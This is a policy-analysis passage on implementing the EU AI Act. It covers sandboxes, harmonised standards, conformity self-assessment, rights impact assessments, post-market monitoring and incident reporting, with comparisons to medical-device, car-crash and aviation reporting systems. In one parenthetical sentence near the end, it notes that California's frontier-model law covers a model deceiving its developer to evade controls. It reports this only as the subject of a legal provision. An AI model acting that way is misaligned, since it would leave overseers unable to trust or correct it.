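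Participants leave a sandbox with a written proof and an exit report. The Commission's draft rules of December 2025 did not treat these documents as a declaration of conformity, according to CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes*. That seems right, since a system may change between the sandbox and the sale. The draft also required authorities to publish annual reports on their sandboxes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. If those reports include the thresholds that authorities accepted and the reasons for accepting them, other companies could use them as informal precedents.

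Sandboxes have been slow to appear. The Act originally required every member state to have one operating by 2 August 2026. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites an August 2025 count by the European Parliament's researchers, in which only Spain had one running. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had communicated no plans. Spain's sandbox had taken in 12 high-risk systems. Outside the EU, the United Kingdom and Norway already had sandboxes for AI, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026).

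The Omnibus moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027 and allowed the AI Office to open a sandbox for the systems it supervises. The detailed rules were published in the Official Journal on 11 November 2026, more than three months after the original deadline for the sandboxes, according to the *KI-forordningen* page of Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law. In September the Commission had also proposed a non-binding Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

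The new deadline for countries to open their sandboxes is four months before the high-risk rules begin for Annex III uses. A company that applies to a sandbox on its opening day could wait three months for an answer and have one month left to test. Most providers of hiring software will have to choose their first metrics and thresholds without an authority's help unless their country opens its sandbox well before the deadline.

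## Checks before a system is sold or used: standards, conformity assessment and rights assessment

A company that gets no help from a sandbox could take its test methods from a European standard, but the standards bodies have not finished the standards on testing. The company must still put its software through conformity assessment before selling it. For CV-sorting software, as for most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, the company carries out this assessment itself. Some of its customers must then assess how the software could affect people's rights.

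### From a legal requirement to a standard

The EU's legislators wrote the requirements in broad terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission first sends the European standards bodies a request that lists the subjects to cover and sets a deadline. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which have had a joint committee, JTC 21, since June 2021. The committee's experts draft the standards, and the national standards bodies comment and vote on them. The Commission reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must accept that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

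A cited standard on accuracy could tell providers how to draw a test sample, which errors to count and how to report the margin of error. An inspector who now has to argue about whether a level of accuracy is "appropriate" could then at least check whether the company had measured it as the standard prescribes. The company would no longer have to explain why its own method is good enough; the authority would have to show that the company departed from the standard or that the standard itself falls short. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard it considers inadequate, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Providers may also ignore a standard and prove compliance in some other way, though few will want the extra work.

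The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's research service. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that they approved the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026. They published it in July. The Commission cited the standard on 14 October in a decision that Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* identifies as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

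In October 2026 the committee was still working on the other standards, including those on risk management, data sets, bias, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for most of the requirements their systems must meet.

Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline and it expects no standard to be cited within a reasonable time. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity. The bodies have already missed their deadlines, so the first condition is met. The Commission has good reason to hesitate, because its specifications could make months of committee work pointless. But a standard that arrives in November 2027 would give providers of hiring software a few weeks to apply it.

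### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and responsibilities that keep its products in line with the Act. Its first paragraph lists 13 elements, including a compliance strategy, test procedures, data management, incident reporting and assigned staff responsibilities. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft standard released for public comment in October 2025, turns this list into instructions, though the final text may differ in places.

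Under the draft, a provider must identify the legal requirements that apply to each of its systems and choose how to meet each one. It can use harmonised standards or common specifications. It can also use other standards or its own solution, but then it must justify the choice and supply objective evidence that the system meets the requirement. Because so few harmonised standards are available, providers will do this often.

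Test plans must contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results and describe the conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. The provider also sets criteria for choosing suppliers, keeps every version of a system traceable to its documents, and writes a description of its quality management system for auditors. Top management must assign responsibility for all this to people with relevant experience. The provider may outsource the work but remains responsible for it.

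All of this would help an inspector, who would find a limit, a date and a name in the file. But the provider chooses the limit, so the CV-sorting company could still set a lenient pass mark for bias.

Some of the draft is only advice. Standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and the draft's clauses on environmental impact and on consulting affected people use "should". In an example about systems for recruiting or managing workers, the draft calls consulting workers and their representatives "essential". But under the clause that the example illustrates, the provider "should consider" consultation, so a company that consulted nobody could still conform.

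EN 18286 resembles the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 and adapts several of its clauses, but differs mainly in purpose. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 manages its AI work to objectives it has largely set itself, and it may be a user of AI rather than a provider. EN 18286 is for providers, and in the draft "quality" means compliance with the Act. A clause-by-clause table in the draft shows no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the strategy for regulatory compliance, or for the chapter on operation and control, which covers suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has therefore done part of the work EN 18286 requires, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

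The scope of the presumption depends on Annex ZA, the table at the back of a harmonised standard that matches its clauses with articles of the law. The draft's table listed the 13 elements of Article 17(1), the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, and Article 72 on monitoring after sale. The published version reportedly covers only Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1). Under the draft, the presumption holds for risk management only if the provider's system complies with Article 9, for which no harmonised standard exists yet.

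If a company followed EN 18286 in full, authorities would therefore presume that it had proper procedures for testing its software, but not that the software had passed the tests. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything". That is a strong claim for a standard that covers how a company organises its work and leaves the product itself to other standards.

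Even the presumption for Article 17 has an odd legal basis. Article 40(1) applies the presumption to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the European Commission's 2025 request to the standards bodies describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15. Article 17 is in the next section of the Act. The European Parliament and Council seem to have assumed that the presumption covers Article 17 too, since the text they added to Article 40(2) in 2026 mentions both sections. This gap will probably cause no trouble, but an authority could raise it in court in a dispute over a provider's quality management.

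### Private bodies and public choices

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, to settle questions about rights as well as technical ones. The rights questions include how large a gap between men's and women's results a provider may tolerate and how much risk remains acceptable. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made a similar observation when opening an inquiry. The bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk systems, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's notice, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

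Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, had counted the committee's members by affiliation. Euronews (2025) reported that 78 of the 143 members, or 55%, came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society. Membership matters because the process runs on consensus, but the count does not show who decides, since national standards bodies cast the votes. Companies employ many of the engineers who know how to test these systems, so an even split between industry and civil society might produce a worse standard on robustness, for example, though the engineers have no such advantage in judging how much bias is acceptable.

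Outsiders cannot easily see how the committee makes its choices. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that all the committee's current projects are confidential and refers anyone who wants details to their national standards body. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied that it did not hold the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

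The finished standards cost money. The online shop iTeh sells the text of EN 18286 on its page titled *Artificial Intelligence*. Charging for the standards is in tension with two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over crushed stone in a Dublin building, the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In March 2024, it ruled for Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that had asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should be able to learn what the law requires of a product.

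The 2024 ruling concerned requests to the Commission for particular documents, and the Court did not decide whether harmonised standards can have copyright protection. A person rejected by hiring software can cite the judgment when asking the Commission for EN 18286, but the Official Journal prints only the standard's reference, not its text. The ruling also did not open up drafts and minutes, which could show what the committee considered and turned down.

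In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, referring to the standards bodies, that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" and could only endorse or refuse a finished standard. When the Ombudsman asked how this fitted the 2016 ruling, which requires the Commission to monitor the work in detail, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking that final drafts match the law. It reported that seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers and that about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. But it maintained that it may not interfere in the technical content once a standard meets the law's objectives.

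The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, as the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also made non-binding suggestions for greater openness, which the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced two days later.

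That outcome seems fair to the Commission, but it leaves the objection to the system mostly unanswered. The usual defence, that standards are voluntary, is weak because a small provider that departs from a harmonised standard has to build its own case for compliance from scratch. A better defence is that the Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and a member state or Parliament can challenge a citation. Both checks work better if outsiders can read the drafts and see who wrote them, and publishing the experts' affiliations would cost almost nothing.

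### The provider's own check

Before the sale, the company with the CV-sorting software must assemble the technical documentation that Article 11 requires. Annex IV lists the contents, which include a description of the system and how the company built it, the data, the test results, an explanation of why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring after sale. The file must also name the harmonised standards the company applied or, where it applied none, describe its own solutions in detail. The company also needs its quality management system in place. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies that have no partner or linked enterprises meet some elements of that system in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do.

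The assessment follows the short "internal control" procedure in Annex VI. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and examines its technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It then checks that its design process and monitoring plan for the software match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs the EU declaration of conformity and takes legal responsibility for the software's compliance. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software, enters the system in the EU database and starts selling.

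Nobody outside the company has to read the file before that point. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight areas in Annex III must use this procedure.

| System | Procedure | Outside body |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit, exams and border control | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses internal control or Annex VII | Only if the provider chooses it |
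| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law | Usually a notified body |

A notified body working under Annex VII assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with full access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters. It also carries out periodic audits, and its certificates for Annex III systems are valid for at most four years. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

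A provider of face recognition software may assess itself only by applying harmonised standards or common specifications, and the ones it needs are delayed and do not exist yet. Unless they arrive before December 2027, all new biometric systems in Annex III will need an outside assessment. Hiring software will not need one, because its provider may assess it without the standards, though against vaguer requirements.

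The Omnibus made the Commission responsible for any third-party assessment required for systems under the AI Office's supervision, but the Commission must entrust the assessment to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. Bodies that already certify medical devices or lifts may assess the AI in them before being separately designated under the Act, if earlier checks covered their independence and competence. They must apply for that designation by 28 January 2028. One recital describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it six months before the rules for AI in products begin. The article itself only sets a deadline for applying, which makes more sense.

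A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. If the CV-sorting company adds a feature that scores video interviews, it needs a new assessment. It doesn't need one for changes the software makes as it learns in use, provided the original file described those changes and their limits. Without such an exception, a provider would have to reassess a learning system every time it learned. But the exception gives companies a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can, and under internal control no outside body checks whether the description is too broad.

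### The case against self-assessment

Critics of this arrangement can build their argument from four premises.

1. A provider profits if its system passes and loses money if it fails.
2. The requirements are vague enough for an interested assessor to pass a poor system without lying.
3. The people whom a poor system harms cannot see the file, and authorities will read few files.
4. An independent body would catch enough poor systems to justify the cost and delay.

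They conclude that the Act should require outside assessment for uses such as hiring.

Providers have a financial motive to declare that their own systems conform. The usual answer to this concern is that the declaration makes the provider liable. A manager who signs a false one risks a fine and the withdrawal of the product, but this threat is weak if an inspection is unlikely. Liability also doesn't address honest self-deception, which is probably more common than fraud, since the people who check the software have often spent two years building it.

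Vague requirements are a problem for outside assessors too. A notified body deciding whether accuracy is "appropriate" works from the same text as the provider, and two bodies might disagree. In most cases the provider can choose its notified body, so it could pick the more lenient one. The vagueness is therefore at least as good a reason to finish the standards as to bring in outside assessors.

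The critics are mostly right that the people harmed lack access. The public entry in the EU database shows that a system exists and what it is for, but not how it performed in tests. An authority can demand the technical file, and a large employer could insist on seeing parts of it before buying. A rejected applicant has no such bargaining power, and a small employer has little.

The legislators doubted that an independent body would do better. They reasoned in a recital that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but that the risks of the other high-risk uses differ, so they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A body that has spent decades testing lifts has no obvious advantage in judging whether a hiring tool treats disabled applicants fairly. Certifiers could learn, but they need paying clients to start, and requiring outside assessment would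 create that demand.

### What went wrong with the PIP implants

Outside certification can also fail badly. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE marking, and its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder of fraud in 2013.

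TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer, PIP, eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. A patient who sued in Germany argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed what PIP was buying. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to arrive unannounced, inspect devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. French courts still later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

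The certifier had looked mainly at the quality system and the documents, and a manufacturer willing to deceive it could keep both in good order. EN 18286 concerns the same kind of evidence. A notified body that relied on it too heavily could approve excellent procedures at a company whose software barely matched them.

After the scandal the EU tightened its rules, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act contains no such requirement, but it gives notified bodies the power to run their own tests. This power is more useful for software than for implants, because a tester can try thousands of CVs on a copy of the software in an afternoon without destroying anything. A provider could still submit one version and sell another. To guard against this, a notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the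 version it tested, which an inspector could check against the version on sale.

The PIP implant case undermines the assumption that an independent body will catch poor products merely because it is independent. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company with long experience, and the manufacturer was paying it. The case does not show that outside checks are useless, since nobody knows how many bad implants certifiers have kept off the market.

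Compulsory outside assessment of hiring software therefore seems premature while notified bodies have no standards to apply, though that may change. Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses without a new law, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether enough notified bodies are available. To judge how well internal control has worked, somebody will have to examine a sample of providers' files and repeat the tests. If the authorities do this in 2028, the Commission will have evidence that the legislators lacked when they made their decision.

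### The deployer's rights assessment

The provider's file cannot cover everything, because the provider does not know how each customer will use its system. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, such as schools or hospitals. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

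A city council that uses the software to sort job applications must therefore write a rights assessment, but a supermarket chain with ten times as many applicants need not. A bank must write one for its loan-scoring system but not for its hiring software. Applicants have the same right to fair treatment whoever owns the employer, although the legislators presumably wanted to spare ordinary companies the paperwork.

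The council must describe the process in which it will use the software, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the software is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks to those groups, how its staff will oversee the software, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one the provider has made. Since the Omnibus, it may also copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which EU data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data.

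Article 27 does not require the council to consult applicants or anyone else, and it sets no level of risk at which the council must abandon the plan. The council could write that the software might disadvantage older applicants, name an employee to watch for this, and go ahead.

The duty is still easier to audit than many others in the Act, because the deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The authority need not approve them, but it keeps a dated record that the deployer cannot change unnoticed. If the council promised that a recruiter would review every rejection and the software logged 4,000 rejections in one night, the breach is clear. Public authorities must also enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, most of which is public.

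In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments, which the AI Office developed with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Uuk reports that it follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a notice explaining which deployers the duty covers and when. Once the template is final, deployers must use it, and it will become an automated online tool. The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027, and the duty begins on 2 December 2027.

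A common form will let authorities compare how different councils describe the risks of the same software, and notice when a council reports none. But it also makes it easy for deployers to paste in the provider's wording. The final template could discourage this by including questions that only the deployer can answer, such as how many applications each recruiter handles in a day and who can overrule the ranking.

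## Monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems

A council's rights assessment and a provider's test results, both produced before anyone depends on a system, describe how it should behave. The AI Act relies on the provider's monitoring after the sale, automatic logs and the deployer's observations to show how the system behaves in use. If a problem is serious enough, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authorities within days.

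### Watching a system in use

Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring by collecting and analysing data on a system's performance for as long as customers use it. Providers must do this "actively and systematically", so waiting for complaints is not enough, and they must use the results to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an inspector can check whether the provider measured what it said it would.

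Article 72 of the Act requires providers to analyse data without specifying how, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. The Commission was supposed to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring software begin. One provider could compare shortlisting rates every month while another sends its customers an annual satisfaction survey, and an authority would have little basis for rejecting the survey until the guidance appears.

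Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs should help people identify risks, monitor the system and notice substantial changes to it. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the match, only for remote biometric identification. For CV-sorting software, a useful entry would contain the date, the software version, a code for the applicant, the score, and whether a recruiter overruled it. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

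The deployer must follow the instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider "immediately", and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

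Automatic monitoring cannot replace these warnings. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were failures in running services, which tend to leave technical traces, but an unfair rejection leaves a log entry that looks like any other.

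### What providers must report, and how fast

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

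The deadlines below come from the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 73* page. They match those in the EU's medical-device law, which allows 15 days in general, 10 for a death and 2 for the most urgent threats.

| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure disruption, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

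A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in several member states. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance lists it as a separate trigger for a report, alongside serious incidents.

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so the provider cannot gain time by investigating slowly. If the period starts when the deployer becomes aware, and the deployer takes the full 24 hours to inform the provider, a provider with a two-day limit has only one day left. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete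 it later.

The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. Since the Omnibus, providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office instead. The AI Office must then inform the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based, which may not be the country where people were harmed. (Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty.)

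After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining a faulty model, for example, could destroy the best evidence of what went wrong, so the provider would be wise to keep an exact copy of the old version. The provider does not need the authorities' permission to make changes, so it can still fix a dangerous fault quickly.

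The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

### When the duty starts

The Omnibus made it hard to determine when the monitoring and incident reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties of providers and deployers. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European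 Union* entry on the Omnibus describes this as bringing the duties forward for AI in regulated products, because the original Act had delayed everything connected with those products until August 2027.

Hardly any provider can be required to report incidents yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The exemption in Article 111 for systems already on the market by then also covers the reporting duty in Article 73. The sensible reading is that reporting starts with the other high-risk duties, since it would be odd to require reports from August 2026 about systems that need not keep logs until December 2027.

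The exemption matters more than the date. If private employers in 2030 still use hiring software that went on sale in 2026 and whose design hasn't changed, its provider will have no duty under Article 73 to report that it discriminates. The provider of a competing product launched in 2028 will have that duty.

The guidance on Article 73 is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September. The consultation closed on 7 November 2025 (Freshfields, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but the Commission had still not published one that summer (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). Companies building their monitoring systems now have to work from the draft,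 which is a problem because the Act leaves many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025).

### Malfunctions, hazards and near misses

The Commission wants to align its approach with the OECD's where possible. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a near miss is a hazard that almost led to one.

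A malfunction is a fault in how the system works, whether or not it harms anyone. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* (2025) lists examples from the draft guidance, including misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A system can also do harm without malfunctioning, as when hiring software accurately reproduces the prejudices of the recruiters it learned from.

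The table applies the terms to software that stops a lift door from closing on someone's hand.

| Term | Example | Reportable under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The software does not recognise a gloved hand | Only if serious harm follows |
| Hazard | An update makes this error more common in every lift | No |
| Near miss | The door closes on a glove, but the passenger pulls free unhurt | No |
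| Incident | The passenger has bruised fingers | No, because the harm is not serious |
| Serious incident | The passenger loses two fingers | Yes |

### A wrong diagnosis that a doctor accepted

Suppose software that reads scans marks a tumour as harmless, and the radiologist agrees. The hospital discovers the mistake eight months later, and the patient dies. The radiologist made the final decision, but the definition of a serious incident includes those to which a system leads "indirectly". If a doctor's agreement broke the causal link, most high-risk systems would fall outside the reporting duty in Article 73, because they operate under human oversight.

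The cause is still hard to establish. The tumour might have killed the patient anyway, and the radiologist might have missed it without the software. A good log could help by showing whether the radiologist formed an opinion before or after seeing the software's result. But the hospital found the mistake after eight months, and the Act only requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The log may therefore be gone, unless medical-records law or the hospital's own policy required longer storage.

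The provider would not report this death under Article 73 anyway. For AI in medical devices, that article covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and harm to health is reported through the system for devices. A similar limit applies to providers of Annex III systems that have equivalent reporting duties under other laws, and Taylor Wessing mentions financial services and critical infrastructure as examples. This spares companies from reporting the same event twice, but a count of reports under the AI Act will leave out many of the deaths and injuries in which AI played a part.

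### Bias across thousands of decisions

The exemption for medical devices does not help with hiring software, because no older system collects reports of unfair rejections. Suppose the software shortlists 30% of men but, because of bias, only 27% of equally qualified women. For every 10,000 women who apply, 300 lose a place on a shortlist. None of them can tell, because each sees only her own rejection, and the recruiter sees a plausible list of candidates.

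The employer is unlikely to notice either. A standard significance test would require results for about 3,500 men and 3,500 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point gap. An employer with 400 applicants a year, half of them women, would need almost 18 years to collect them. A provider that pooled results from 50 such employers could collect them in a little over four months. Monitoring for bias is therefore mainly the provider's job, but the employers have the results, so the provider would be wise to secure access to them in its contracts.

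Pooling data on ethnicity or disability is harder because Article 4a bars employers from passing it to anyone else. Employers could perhaps send the provider group totals instead of personal records, although applicants in a group of three might be easy to identify. This safeguard for applicants' data could therefore prevent the provider, the only party with enough cases, from detecting the bias.

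Even a provider that finds the gap may not know whether it is a serious incident. A statistical difference does not automatically breach equality law, and only a court can decide whether it does, perhaps years later. The provider could argue that it knew of a gap but not of an infringement, so the 15-day reporting period never began. If the software had the same effect in several member states, the case might count as a widespread infringement, which has a two-day deadline, a strangely short time to report something that took years to notice.

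A provider can avoid becoming aware of bias by not looking for it. Article 72 partly addresses this, because an authority can prove a failure to monitor much more easily than it can prove what the provider knew. The monitoring plan could also define in advance when the provider counts as aware. For example, the provider could compare shortlisting rates every three months and start an investigation if the ratio falls below 0.8. In this example the ratio is 0.9, so that trigger would miss the bias. A better trigger would account for the number of applicants and respond to smaller gaps as the data accumulate.

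The Commission's reporting template could make things worse. Sidhu and colleagues find that its question about who was affected focuses narrowly on users, who in the case of hiring software are recruiters rather than applicants. The OECD's framework covers a wider range of people.

### Cars, medical devices and aircraft

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting systems for AI, partly because other industries have learned from them. They argue that reports reduce the information gap between companies and government, and can reveal harms that existing regulators have the power to address. Three American systems show how much the usefulness of reporting depends on its design.

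| System | Who reports | What they report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with automated driving | Carmakers and operators | Crashes that meet set criteria | No mileage with which to compare the counts |
| Medical devices | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and, from manufacturers and importers, some malfunctions | Many events go unreported |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, voluntarily | Unsafe situations, including near misses | Cannot show how common a problem is |

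The road safety regulator NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. A crash is relatively easy to define and date, and NHTSA publishes the data. Its first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems over about ten months, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these figures to rank manufacturers, because they did not account for the number of vehicles or the distance driven. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, so Tesla learned of crashes that other carmakers might have missed in their own vehicles, and better monitoring of this kind can make a company's record look worse.

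Honest reporting also needs enforcement. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, whom another car had already hit, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports and later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

The US Food and Drug Administration receives more than two million medical-device reports a year, but it may still not hear about most problems. In 1986 government auditors found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the agency. Congress then required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries too. The 1986 figure is old, but it shows how much a regulator can miss when the people closest to the harm have no duty to report it. Even when reports reach the regulator, the public may not see them. In 2019 the agency released 5.7 million reports that manufacturers had filed outside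 its main public database over two decades.

NASA, not the regulator that can punish pilots, runs the aviation reporting system. It removes names from the reports, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Nobody can calculate what share of near misses goes unreported, because the total is unknown. The reports can reveal that a problem exists, but NASA warns that the number of reports does not measure how often it happens.

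Article 73 resembles the crash and device reporting systems, with named companies, fixed deadlines and possible penalties. That design should work reasonably well for injuries, but much less well for biased hiring, where there is no wreck or patient to prompt a report. A confidential channel for recruiters and engineers to report suspected problems would complement Article 73.

### Should near misses be reportable?

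A near miss can reveal the same hazard as an accident without the harm. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The accident helped bring about aviation's confidential reporting system.

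Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose work Sidhu and colleagues discuss, want mandatory AI reporting to include near misses and incidents of any severity. One argument is that harms that look insignificant separately can be severe in total, as with the 300 women.

However, requiring companies to report near misses would create more work for them and for authorities, especially if officials have to read each report. An authority that receives 50,000 reports of odd chatbot answers might miss an important one. Near misses are also hard to define. A wrong answer that a person corrects could count as one, but correcting wrong answers is the purpose of human oversight. And a company that must report every near miss or risk a fine has a reason to record fewer of them.

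The EU's legislators considered the wider version. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm, wording close to that of the EU's medical-device law, but the final definition requires actual harm. Medical AI is therefore still subject to near-miss reporting under device law, while the software in the lift is not subject to it under Article 73. (California's law on frontier models covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.)

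Article 20 narrows this gap. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authority, even if nobody has been hurt. If the lift software often fails to recognise gloves, the incident in which the passenger pulled free revealed such a risk. However, the provider can still argue that a single close call was a fluke, and so not report it.

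A narrow duty to report incidents seems best. American medical device manufacturers must report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and the AI Act could use a similar test. Less serious incidents would fit better in a voluntary, confidential system run by an independent body, since people report their own mistakes more readily to someone who can't fine them.

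### Why raw counts mislead

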